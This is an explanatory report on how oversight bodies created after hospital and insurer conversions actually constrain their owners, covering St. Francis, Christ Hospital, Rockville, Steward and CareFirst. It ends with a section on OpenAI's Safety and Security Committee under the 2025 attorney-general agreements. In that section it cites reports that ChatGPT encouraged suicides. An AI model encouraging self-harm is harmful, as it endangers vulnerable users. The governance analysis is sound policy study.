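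But ownership does not guarantee influence. The Rhode Island nonprofit owned 15 percent of two hospitals that lost money, and holding half the seats did little for it. Where the hospitals make money, as in Austin, the co-owner has a different problem, because closing an unprofitable ward would increase the foundation's income as well as HCA's. The foundation could reasonably believe it would do more good by spending the extra money on grants. St. David's Foundation's *2023-2025 Lookback Report* (2026) describes a shift from focusing primarily on health care services to addressing the wider conditions that affect people's health. That may be a sensible strategy for a health charity, but it is less reassuring for patients who depend on an unprofitable service and expect the foundation's governors to defend it.

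The tax exemption partly offsets this temptation, because the foundation risks losing it if the hospitals stop serving the community or HCA takes control of them. The threat of an audit may therefore provide some of the oversight that St. David's own governors might not. In the 1990s they held half the board seats and could dismiss the chief executive, but the charity care reports did not appear until the IRS started asking questions.

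## California, New Jersey and Connecticut: boards the owner had only to consult or seat

Most of the local bodies that regulators create after a hospital sale can't block the owner's decisions, unlike the governors appointed by St. David's in Austin, who can refuse to pass a budget. The owner must ask for the local body's opinion, or give one local person a vote, but can then do as it likes. California, New Jersey and Connecticut have each used a version of this arrangement.

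### The local board at St. Francis

St. Francis Medical Center, in Lynwood, Los Angeles County, is a 384-bed hospital with a trauma centre. It belonged to the Daughters of Charity, a Catholic nonprofit system that was short of money. In December 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved a deal that let an affiliate of the investment firm BlueMountain Capital manage the system, with an option to buy it later.

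*Proposed Change in Governance and Control of Daughters of Charity Health System* (2015), the California Attorney General's approval letter, set conditions on the deal. One created a "Local Governing Board of Directors" for ten years, alongside the hospital's actual board. Under this condition, the actual board "shall consult with" the local board before changing the hospital's medical care, charity care or community programmes, or spending money on buildings and equipment. The consultation had to take place at least 60 days before a change took effect, except in an emergency, which the condition did not define.

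The local board's members had to include:

- the hospital's chief of staff and other doctors who practised there;
- one person designated by the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors;
- community representatives from the 30 ZIP codes that supplied about 80 percent of the hospital's patients, at least one of them from a local health care advocacy group.

Harris did not set the board's size or say who would choose the community representatives, so the hospital could presumably pick most of the members. The county's designee was probably the most independent member. The condition did not give the board any staff, lawyer or budget, or require the hospital to answer its objections.

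The board did have two useful rights. The hospital had to send the board the same documents on staffing, services and technology needs that it sent to the county. The board also had to approve the hospital's annual compliance report before it went to the attorney general. The board could have refused approval to alert the attorney general to a problem, but it could not have stopped a service cut that way.

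The California Attorney General had written an earlier version in February 2015 for Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain that dropped its bid 17 days later. Prime returned after the system went bankrupt, and Harris's successor as attorney general, Xavier Becerra, set new terms in *Verity Sale of St. Francis Medical Center to Prime Healthcare* (2020). The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | February 2015 (Prime) | December 2015 (BlueMountain) | July 2020 (Prime) |
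|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the local board's existence | Ten years | Ten years | Ten years |
| Notice before a change | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Annual compliance report | The local board must approve it | The local board must approve it | The local board may comment, and its comments form part of the report |
| Minimum charity care | $18.1 million a year for 11 fiscal years | $16.6 million a year for 11 fiscal years | $10.2 million a year for six fiscal years |
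| Minimum children's beds | 14 | 14 | Five |

By 2020 the board had lost its only power to withhold approval. The change may have weakened the board less than it seems, because a board that approves a report also vouches for it, and the attorney general learns very little from a simple approval. A written comment can describe a problem in detail, and Prime has to pass it on. But the attorney general receives that comment up to four months after the fiscal year ends, and the service may have ended long before then.

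### What the buyers fought over

Buyers and sellers seem to have regarded the local board as a small concession. In 2019 another bidder, Strategic Global Management, which never completed the purchase, went through the 2015 conditions in the California Attorney General's *Schedule 8.6*. It accepted the local board for the rest of its ten-year term, but refused to take on the pension obligations or commit to keeping cancer care, and wanted to cut the charity care minimum to $8 million. It also accepted some expensive conditions, such as meeting earthquake standards through 2030, so its willingness to keep the board doesn't prove that the board was worthless.

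When Prime bought the hospital the following year, the seller objected to three of Becerra's conditions as too burdensome. Those conditions concerned the amounts of charity care and community benefit spending, according to Repertoire's *Verity gets green light to sell 384-bed hospital to Prime Healthcare* (2020). A bankruptcy judge let the sale go ahead over Becerra's objections. The consultation requirement was not part of the dispute.

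The local board had no right to be consulted about a sale, although a new owner could affect the hospital more than almost any single service change. A consultant's timeline in the California Attorney General's *Effect of the Asset Purchase Agreement between Verity Health System of California* (2020) lists decisions on the Prime sale by the hospital's governing board and its parent's board, but none by the local board.

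Public evidence of the local board's work is hard to find, whether minutes, a dissenting vote or a plan that the hospital changed after consulting it. The board may still have met regularly and even influenced the hospital, since private advice leaves little evidence. But it probably seldom took its disagreements to the press, one of the few ways an advisory body can apply pressure, since that would have left a public record. The compliance reports sent to the attorney general should show whether the board approved or commented on them.

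### A closure the attorney general held up

The best Californian evidence that a duty to consult can matter is a 2002 case that involved no standing board. The for-profit chain Tenet had bought two Daniel Freeman hospitals in Los Angeles County for $55 million. They were losing $23 million a year, and Tenet soon planned to close the one in Marina del Rey, which treated only about 40 acute-care patients a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Closure Blocked*.

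Attorney General Bill Lockyer ordered Tenet not to close Daniel Freeman Hospital until the company had met the conditions of its purchase. His spokeswoman said Tenet had not submitted documents "proving that it solicited public input" or consulted local health organisations, elected officials or hospital employees before it decided to close the hospital. California Healthline's *Attorney General Orders Tenet Not To Close Daniel Freeman Hospital* reported that Tenet had also failed to prove that its publicity told residents where else they could get charity care or care under public insurance programmes. Tenet replied that it had "a long list of people we consulted in the community" and promised to try to resolve any remaining barriers.

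The requirement had force because Lockyer demanded proof and treated its absence as a reason to stop the closure. He also asked whether Tenet had consulted before making the decision, a stricter test than at St. Francis, where the hospital counts 60 days back from the date the change takes effect. But Tenet could satisfy the requirement without keeping the hospital open, by talking to more people and documenting the conversations.

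### Ninety days to close a unit

Prime closed a maternity unit at another of its hospitals, Centinela Hospital Medical Center, in 2023, and the timetable shows how little time a consultation might have. Centinela announced the closure on 25 July, 92 days before it was due to take effect, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prime hospital ends maternal care*. According to the hospital's public notice (2023), the closure on 25 October would remove 17 perinatal beds and nine neonatal intensive care beds and affect about 72 employees.

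Suppose the chain that owns Alder Falls General, the invented hospital from earlier, decides on day 0 to close a unit there on day 90. The hospital's local board has the same rights as the one at St. Francis.

The chain has 30 days to consult the board, but it can tell its staff and the newspapers first, so the board may get no early warning. By day 30 some nurses have accepted other jobs, which makes the unit harder to save.

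Between days 30 and 60, the board meets and asks for patient numbers, the unit's accounts and the distance to the nearest alternative. It is entitled to documents on staffing and services, but no rule clearly entitles it to the accounts. It can also check whether the attorney general's conditions protect the unit, which is probably the most useful thing it can do. At St. Francis, for example, Prime had to keep 50 perinatal beds for ten years, so the board could have asked the attorney general to go to court over the closure of the maternity ward. The list of protected services did not include skilled nursing.

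Between days 60 and 90, if the unit has no such protection, the board can vote against the closure and publish its reasons. The county's designee can raise the matter with the elected supervisors. The board can also ask for concessions, such as a later date, transport for patients or a transfer agreement with another hospital. On day 90 the unit closes unless the chain has reversed its decision.

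The board is in a stronger position if the chain makes a mistake. If the chain forgets to consult it until day 50, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the full 60 days, which would move the closure to day 110. That 20-day delay is more than the board could achieve by voting against the closure.

There is still a reasonable case for consultation. An owner that has to explain its plan to local doctors may learn that the nearest alternative is already full, and change the plan before anyone is hurt. The board can also record what the owner promised and what members warned about, and the attorney general can use that record later. Early warning is most valuable for changes the public would not otherwise hear about, such as a stricter charity care policy or a cancelled equipment purchase. It adds less for cuts to emergency services. A 2017 California Legislature bill digest noted that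 hospitals already had to give the state's public health department and others at least 90 days' notice of those cuts.

The case against consultation is that it can help the owner more than the patients. After one meeting, the owner can tell the regulator and the press that it consulted the community, even if every board member objected. Local people may also spend the 60 days preparing for a meeting that cannot change the outcome instead of looking for a lawyer. The regulator may think it has dealt with local concerns and ask for fewer promises it can enforce.

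A consultation board seems worth having alongside protected services and a regulator willing to sue, but it is a poor substitute for either. Owners sometimes disregard much stronger rules. In October 2024 California sued AHMC Healthcare, which had bought two other former Daughters of Charity hospitals south of San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *California Sues Hospital Owner for Scaling Back Services* (2024) reported the state's allegation that AHMC had made cuts without the attorney general's consent, affecting an emergency department, a skilled nursing facility, a stroke certification and cardiac laboratories. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Specific Performance, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state asked the court to enforce the conditions. If the allegations are true, AHMC would have had little reason to worry about a board it only had to consult.

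### New Jersey's advisory groups

New Jersey's health department has required community advisory groups as a condition of hospital transfers. It imposes such conditions through a certificate of need, the state permit a buyer must obtain for the transfer. The groups are meant to tell the hospital what local residents think, but they have no vote on its decisions.

The New Jersey Administrative Code makes these conditions part of the hospital's licensing requirements and gives the owner 30 days to contest them. If the owner later breaks one, the department can take action against the licence or refuse the owner's next application for a certificate. The department doesn't have to wait for a successor foundation to sue, as North Carolina did at Mission.

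The threat to the licence isn't very credible, though, because suspending it when an owner stops holding advisory meetings would hurt patients more than the owner. It is more practical for the department to refuse a later application, especially in Hudson County, where hospitals have changed hands often.

New Jersey officials reviewed proposed ownership changes at Christ Hospital in Jersey City and at Bayonne Medical Center. During each review, they could have asked whether the existing owner had listened to local people and weighed the answer in their decision. Christ Hospital had been in financial distress for several years when Prime applied to buy it in late 2011, and the application led to questions about Prime's other hospitals, according to a staff review by the New Jersey Department of Health. By 2022 the hospital's ownership was entirely for-profit. The department's *Transfer of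 Ownership* letter (2023) approved a new structure that included a nonprofit. Bayonne Medical Center, which also carried the CarePoint name, needed its own approval when a for-profit company, Hudson Regional Hospitals, took it over for $13 million. That application took a year and ended with the department's *Transfer of Ownership* letter (2025).

They probably did not do so consistently. HPAE (2014), a union of health care workers, accused the department of reviewing only superficially how transfers affected access to care. It also said that officials had refused to use their full authority to examine buyers' records, and that lax enforcement had emboldened some hospitals to skirt the conditions of their certificates. The union bargains with hospitals, so it has its own reasons to want stricter supervision. But if it was even partly right, an advisory group that complained to the department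 could not count on a response.

There is no readily available account of what an advisory group told the owners of Christ Hospital, or of any decision that changed as a result. As with St. Francis, a group may still have met, and the owners may have listened. But without such an account, residents have no simple way to check whether the owners took their advice, and the department gets little public pressure to check for them.

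### One vote in Connecticut

Connecticut required hospital owners to give a community representative a vote on the board itself. The requirement applied to the hospitals acquired in 2016 by Prospect, which also bought the two Rhode Island hospitals. Prospect and Eastern Connecticut Health Network had applied for approval in October 2015, according to the Connecticut Office of Health Care Access's *Proposed Final Decision*. The network ran Manchester Memorial Hospital and the smaller Rockville General Hospital in Vernon.

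Prospect could easily outvote a single representative. In Rhode Island, community directors held half the seats and still were not kept informed. A reserved seat is also a poor way to warn the public, because a director has a duty to keep the hospital company's secrets. A member of the St. Francis local board who heard about a planned closure would probably have been freer to call a newspaper than a Connecticut director would have been.

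Prospect ended some services at Rockville from March 2020, as the pandemic took hold in the United States. Connecticut's Office of Health Strategy opened an inquiry and settled it on 23 May 2025, four months after Prospect filed for bankruptcy. Prospect agreed to preserve the remaining services, including emergency care in Vernon, according to the office's *Office of Health Strategy Requires Preservation of Current Rockville General Hospital Services* (2025).

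Several terms of the settlement covered information that a community representative might have been expected to make public. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that Prospect had to give public notice of the services it had already ended and announce that it was consolidating Rockville with Manchester Memorial. It also had to prepare a plan for Rockville with community input and hold a public forum within 60 days.

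Five years after the cuts began, the state still thought it had to make Prospect tell residents about them. It isn't clear who held the community seat in 2020, or whether the requirement was still in force. The representative may have objected in private and lost the vote, or may never have had a vote on the cuts. In any of these cases, the seat did not lead to the public notice that the state later demanded.

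The state also obtained a $300,000 claim in Prospect's bankruptcy for the ended services, subject to the court's approval. Hartford HealthCare, a nonprofit system, later applied to buy the network's assets. By then Rockville was no longer a separate hospital, and the Connecticut Office of Health Strategy's *Transfer of Ownership of a Health Care Facility (Hospital) in Bankruptcy Protection* lists it as a campus of Manchester Memorial.

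## Catholic identity agreements and CareFirst: bodies charged with the mission

The local boards in California, New Jersey and Connecticut dealt mainly with services, such as a maternity ward or a trauma centre. When a for-profit company buys a Catholic hospital, the local bishop is usually concerned more broadly with keeping it Catholic. A buyer that is not Catholic cannot become the hospital's religious sponsor, according to Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association. The seller, the buyer and the bishop therefore have to find another way to oversee the hospital's religious identity. In Boston and in Manchester, New Hampshire, they did so by contract.

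Maryland faced a related problem with CareFirst, a nonprofit health insurer that did not convert because the state refused its sale to the for-profit insurer WellPoint in 2003. Legislators then rewrote the rules for CareFirst's board and required a committee to oversee its mission. The committee is part of the company it oversees, unlike a bishop, who is outside the company that owns the hospital.

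### Who decides what counts as Catholic

In 2010 Caritas Christi, a nonprofit system of six Catholic hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, agreed to sell its hospitals to Steward Health Care, which the investment firm Cerberus had set up to buy them. Caritas had old buildings, heavy debts and badly underfunded pensions for about 13,000 people. Two national Catholic systems had turned it down in 2007, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010). Steward's price, about $495 million, was the total of the debts, pension obligations and other liabilities it would pay off or take on.

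The Archdiocese of Boston had given up control of Caritas in 2008, but the sale still needed the archbishop's approval. On 30 April 2010, four months before he approved the sale, the archdiocese and Steward made a "Stewardship Agreement". It required all six hospitals to follow the Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services, the American bishops' rules for Catholic hospitals.

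The Directives are best known for their prohibitions, including those on abortion and sterilisation, but most of them cover other subjects, as Caritas's lawyer, Jedrey (2010), told the attorney general. They call on a Catholic hospital to serve poor and uninsured people and to respect its employees' right to organise. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) can also change the text, and its *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2018) replaced all earlier editions.

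The archdiocese alone decided what the Directives meant for Steward's hospitals, and according to Jedrey, no court could review its interpretation. The hospitals kept their own ethics committees, but the archbishop made the final decision in a dispute and could hire a medical ethicist, according to The Boston Pilot's *Agreement will assure Catholic identity of Caritas hospitals*. The archdiocese later appointed Peter Cataldo as its first chief health care ethicist. He had previously been on call day and night at Catholic Medical Center to advise doctors and nurses on difficult cases, according to The Boston Pilot's *Archdiocese names first chief health care ethicist*.

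In Boston, if the archdiocese and Steward disagreed about whether a procedure broke the Directives, the archdiocese's judgement decided the matter. The advisory board in Asheville lacks this power because HCA makes the first judgement about whether it has "discontinued" a service.

### A $25 million exit

Steward could end the Catholic identity agreement if it decided, in its sole discretion, that following any of the Directives was "materially burdensome" to the company or to any of the hospitals. The agreement didn't define that phrase, according to *$25m fee to split hospitals, diocese*, a Boston Globe story that the Massachusetts Nurses Association reposted. If it ended the agreement, Steward would have to pay $25 million to a charity chosen by the archdiocese, remove all Catholic symbols, and stop using the name of any pope or saint.

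The archdiocese could also end the agreement if it decided that even one hospital was breaking the Directives. Steward would owe the same $25 million unless a law had forced it to break them. Each side could therefore decide on its own whether it had grounds to leave.

Martha Coakley, then attorney general, looked closely at the payment because the archbishop had a possible conflict of interest. In deciding whether to approve the sale, he owed a fiduciary duty to Caritas and could not put the archdiocese's interests first. Taking extra money for his approval would have breached that duty. The $25 million would go to a public charity under the attorney general's supervision, and Coakley expected the archdiocese to use it for new health programmes or to replace ones that Caritas or Steward had funded. She did not want it to replace the archdiocese's existing spending. In Rhode Island, by contrast,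 the holder of the community's board seats could give them up for cash that went to a pension plan.

The parties did not use a formula to set the fee. Coakley understood that they wanted it low enough not to endanger the hospitals' finances and high enough to stop Steward from leaving merely for convenience. It is hard to tell whether they got it right. The fee was about 5 percent of the purchase price. Caritas had been spending about $3 million a year on pastoral care and related services, so even if Steward had left and stopped all of that spending, it would have needed more than eight years to recover the fee. It could have recovered the fee much sooner by offering a profitable service that the Directives ruled out.

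Some Catholics thought the exit clause defeated the purpose of the agreement. C.J. Doyle of the Catholic Action League of Massachusetts called Coakley's report "a decisive turning point" in the loss of Catholic health care around Boston, according to The Boston Pilot's *AG approves Caritas Christi sale*. Catholic World Report's *The Terms of the Agreement* (2011) found that the hospitals would clearly remain Catholic on paper, but still described the question of their Catholic identity as stubbornly unresolved. Coakley thought that Steward had a legitimate interest in running its business, that the archdiocese had one in its own teaching, and that the two might someday prove incompatible. This seems right, since few buyers would accept rules that somebody else can reinterpret without limit unless they also had a way out.

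### What the archdiocese kept when Steward failed

The archdiocese had shown before the sale that it could make the hospitals give up a business opportunity. Caritas had planned a joint venture with the insurer Centene, whose health plan would have had to cover abortion and sterilisation under state rules. Anti-abortion activists objected for months. On 26 June 2009, days before the venture was due to start, the archdiocese announced that Caritas was giving up its stake, according to The Catholic Post's *Boston Catholic health care system withdraws from planned partnership* (2009). This case was unusually easy for outsiders to monitor, because anyone who compared the state's list of required benefits with the Directives could see the conflict.

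No comparable public confrontation with Steward seems to have followed. The agreement apparently lasted as long as Steward was solvent, and WBUR (2024) reported that the hospitals were only breaking with their old Catholic practices in the autumn of 2024. Fourteen years is long compared with most promises hospital buyers make. But it is unclear how often Steward wanted to do something the Directives prohibited, so the agreement may have lasted as much because of a lack of conflict as because of the archdiocese's authority.

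Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. The archbishop's lawyers complained to the court that Steward's plan to sell the hospitals ignored the 2010 agreement, according to a Boston Herald story reposted by Middleboro Review 2 (2024). The new operators could choose whether to keep the hospitals Catholic. The archdiocese demanded that St. Elizabeth's, Good Samaritan and Holy Family change their names and return certain items. Boston Medical Center had taken over the first two and renamed them BMC Brighton and BMC South, according to CBS News' *Boston Medical Center Health System renames Good Samaritan and St. Elizabeth's hospitals*.

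It is also unclear whether anyone ever paid the $25 million. Steward owed billions of dollars, and a claim for money would have competed with those of its other creditors. The archdiocese had a stronger claim to the crucifixes and the names, because its lawyers could argue that Steward had never owned them. A mission body worried about the owner going bankrupt is probably safer keeping ownership of something the owner needs than relying on a promised penalty.

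The name and crucifixes at Carney Hospital in Dorchester did not help its patients when Steward closed it. In a letter to the court on 30 July 2024, the archdiocese's lawyers asked for the hospital's religious items but did not oppose the closure, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Catholic church lawyers want 'religious items' at Carney Hospital returned*. The archdiocese may have had no legal ground to oppose it, because the right to enforce the sale contract's public-interest promises belonged to the state, not the archdiocese, and Steward's promise to keep the hospitals open had covered at most five years.

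John O'Gorman, who had campaigned against the 2010 sale, told the National Catholic Reporter that "every safeguard that we had failed". The agreement did fail to keep the hospitals Catholic after their owner collapsed, but it gave the archdiocese control over the use of the Catholic name, and the archdiocese used that control when the new owners arrived.

### The bishop's role in Manchester

HCA's purchase of Catholic Medical Center gave the Bishop of Manchester more ways to take part in running the hospital than Boston's agreement is known to have given the archbishop. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Report of the Director of Charitable Trusts* (2025) describes a "Catholic Identity Commitment Agreement" between HCA, the bishop and the successor foundation. HCA must write a policy for complying with the Directives and get the bishop's approval for it and every later change. HCA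 also needs his approval to change the hospital's mission and values statements and to choose its vice president for mission integration. He has the right to advise on the choice of chief executive but cannot veto it. He also appoints one member of the board's ethics and mission committee.

The agreement also requires HCA to provide chaplains, certain sacraments and a daily Mass, and to keep crucifixes and other religious art on display. Senior managers must attend Catholic formation, or religious training. The bishop can check these things by walking through the building, but no one can check a promise to maintain the quality of cancer care that way.

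Bishop Peter Libasci used his influence before the sale, when HCA still needed his support. He sat on the hospital's board himself throughout the search for a buyer, although he could have sent a delegate. He had the hospital's team meet the Archbishop of Miami, where HCA had run a Catholic hospital under the Directives since 2011. The deal also needed the Holy See's approval, and confirmation of all the church approvals arrived on 6 December 2024, a month before the state published its decision.

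Libasci called the identity agreement a critical part of the sale, and he seems to have bargained hardest over religion. That was his job, but it left the state to obtain the stronger protections for the maternity ward.

If HCA breaks the agreement, the two sides must first go through a dispute procedure. If the bishop then decides that HCA is in breach, he can end the agreement, and the hospital loses its Catholic identity. The state's report mentions no payment like Boston's $25 million. Losing the identity would hurt HCA if patients, staff and donors valued it. But ending the agreement is the bishop's strongest sanction, and it would also free HCA from the Directives if HCA came to see them as a burden.

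The bishop is also the foundation's sole member and approves its trustees, and the foundation enforces many of HCA's promises about services. If he cared about a threatened ward, he could press the foundation to object, even though the identity agreement gave him no vote on closing it. But his power also makes the foundation less independent, and he might prefer to preserve a good relationship with HCA in case of a religious dispute.

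### CareFirst's mission committee

The Maryland General Assembly passed its CareFirst reform in 2003 as an emergency measure. The first version of the bill called for replacing some of the company's directors, and a later draft barred the insurance commissioner from approving a takeover. Legislators had evidently lost confidence in the existing board.

By law, the mission of nonprofit health insurers like CareFirst is to offer affordable and accessible insurance, support efforts to help people without insurance, and promote a health care system that meets the needs of everyone in the areas they serve. The Maryland General Assembly's *2010 Maryland Code* (2010) also requires each insurer to develop goals and strategies for carrying out this mission. The law therefore set CareFirst's aims but left most of the planning to its managers.

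The Maryland General Assembly set the required make-up of the board by statute and changed it again in 2022, in *Chapter 304 (House Bill 106)*. But the statute had the board's own nominating committee find and recommend new directors, so the state could decide what kinds of people should sit on the board without choosing each of them.

The Maryland General Assembly's *2013 Maryland Code* (2013) also lists a "mission oversight committee" responsible for how the company's officers act. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Md. Code Ann., Insurance § 14-115.1* (2026), officers must act in good faith, in what they reasonably believe to be the company's best interests, and consistently with the mission. An officer who raised premiums to build up reserves could plausibly claim to meet all three duties, and the committee would have had trouble showing otherwise.

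Pay and finances, the two subjects most likely to cause a fight over the mission, were at least partly the responsibility of other committees. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Insurance Section 14-115* assigned proposed pay guidelines to a compensation committee, and budgets and long-range financial objectives to a finance committee. The mission committee could presumably have raised either subject, but other directors considered both first.

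Officials outside the company settled the best-known disputes. CareFirst's former chief executive, William Jews, was due about $18 million after he left in 2006, and in 2008 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Ralph Tyler, cut the payment roughly in half. The argument over surplus, the reserves beyond what an insurer needs to pay claims, was fiercest in Washington, D.C., where a CareFirst affiliate operates. The city's insurance commissioner first found the affiliate's surplus was not excessive. DC Appleseed, an advocacy group, challenged that finding, and in 2012 the city's highest court sent the case back. In 2014 the commissioner's office decided the surplus was too large.

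It isn't clear whether the mission committee discussed either subject in private, and directors may have persuaded managers to drop other plans that never became public. But Tyler could order the company to pay less and DC Appleseed could ask judges to overturn a decision, while serving on the committee gave its members neither power.

Maryland's legislators seem to have relied on more than the committee. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Insurance Section 14-102* required CareFirst to report quarterly to a joint legislative committee from December 2003 to June 2005. After that, it required the insurance commissioner to report yearly to the governor and two legislative committees on whether the company was complying with the law. The yearly report gave an outside official a regular reason to ask about the mission, even when there was no scandal in the news.

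### Why the archdiocese had more authority

The archdiocese seems to have had more authority over Steward than the mission committee had over CareFirst. Steward could not choose, dismiss or outvote the archbishop, whereas the committee was part of the same board that approved the company's plans. The archdiocese could also withdraw the Catholic name on its own. A CareFirst director who thought the company had abandoned its mission would have had to persuade colleagues or go to the regulator.

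The archdiocese also had clearer rules to enforce. A hospital either performs sterilisations or it doesn't, so the archdiocese could recognise a breach without studying the hospital's accounts. CareFirst's mission contains goals that compete for the same money. Lower premiums help members this year, a larger surplus protects them in a bad year, and grants to clinics help people who are not members. Without a rule for ranking these goals, a committee can justify almost any reasonable budget as serving the mission.

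But the archdiocese loses much of its advantage on matters outside the prohibitions. Suppose the owner of Alder Falls General, the invented hospital, had bought it from a Catholic order and then halved the hours of its clinic for uninsured patients. The bishop might well think this broke the Directive on serving the poor, and under an agreement like Boston's nobody could overrule him. His main sanction, though, would be to declare the hospital no longer Catholic, which would be a drastic response to shorter clinic hours and would not restore them.

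## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: what the attorneys general required

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that sits one level above the company it oversees, unlike CareFirst's mission committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the SSC remain a committee of the nonprofit's board. On paper, it can stop OpenAI from releasing a new AI system.

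### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled and which capped investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new PBC run the business, leaving the nonprofit with a minority stake and charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general pushed back, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held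 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened her review of the recapitalization in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her spokesman said the state rarely intervenes in a corporate charter in this way and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. In September 2025, she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that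 ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They warned that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement, Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported.

Bonta's office and the nonprofit signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Jennings issued a conditional Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents have largely the same terms for the SSC, so the quotations below come from California's unless attributed to Delaware's. Together they cover most of the six questions that apply to a hospital's local board, but some important details are in documents that OpenAI has not published.

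### Who appoints and removes its members?

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, which chooses its members. At the closing, the committee had four members: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee before then.

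The attorneys general set no minimum size for the committee and no qualifications for its members. Their only rule about membership is that the chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The California Attorney General's memorandum names Kolter as chair at the closing, but doesn't prevent the Foundation's board from replacing him later with another director who meets that rule.

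The Foundation had nine directors at the closing, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The other three members of the SSC therefore helped direct the company they were overseeing. If the committee decides by majority, they can outvote Kolter, its chair.

The Foundation controls the PBC's board through Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint PBC directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's formal position is much stronger than that of St. David's in Austin, which could appoint only half of its partnership's board.

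Other stockholders cannot appoint PBC directors, but they can remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites the PBC's certificate of incorporation for this. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, supporters need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. Directors will become easier to remove if the Foundation's stake shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares.

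More immediately, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors means little when the same people sit on both boards. Most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the PBC's board. The attorneys general responded by requiring that, within a year of the deal, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. This director does not have to join the SSC.

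OpenAI says it wants the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know the business and can carry out the Foundation's decisions without a fight between the boards. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the critics' statement, accepted part of the argument in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. But he would have preferred nearly the reverse of the actual arrangement, with about two shared directors and the rest independent.

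### What information must it receive?

Kolter, as chair, has the right to observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. The PBC must give him everything it regularly shares with its directors, and anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. It helps that OpenAI promised this to a state official in writing, because the new community directors at CharterCARE could not even get the schedule of board meetings.

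However, the right depends on what managers tell the PBC's board. If an engineering team finds a serious flaw and nobody reports it to the directors, this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it. The attorneys general did not list test results or incident reports that the SSC must see. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive regular technical reports and updates on monitoring after release. The memorandum doesn't repeat this.

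### Which decisions need its consent?

The SSC's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. The California Attorney General quotes only a short passage of the resolution, which gives the committee the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, as they develop and deploy models. OpenAI has not published the rest.

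Another clause of the memorandum matters more than the power to oversee and review, because it confirms that the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for how much risk it will accept, but it cannot defeat an SSC order by showing that a model stayed within them. In Asheville, HCA could argue that it needed no consent because it had not "discontinued" a service. By contrast, the SSC doesn't have to show that OpenAI crossed a comparable threshold, as long as the issue concerns safety or security.

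The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the business, so a committee of its board could give the business orders. The PBC now has its own board, and the contract must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring.

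OpenAI has not published this contract either, and the word "effective" can be read in at least two ways. Suppose the company wants to launch a model and the four members split two to two. If the launch needs the committee's approval, the company has to wait, but if the committee can only order a halt, the launch goes ahead because no majority voted to stop it. The local boards at Mission had the first kind of power, since HCA needed their written consent.

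In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", and that this included authority to delay a release. It did not explain whether the full board could overrule the committee. The attorneys general describe the authority as the committee's own, which suggests that it can act alone, but the unpublished resolution may qualify this.

It is also uncertain how early the SSC can intervene. A model can cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and a pause in training could count as a mitigation measure. But the only measure the attorneys general named was halting a release.

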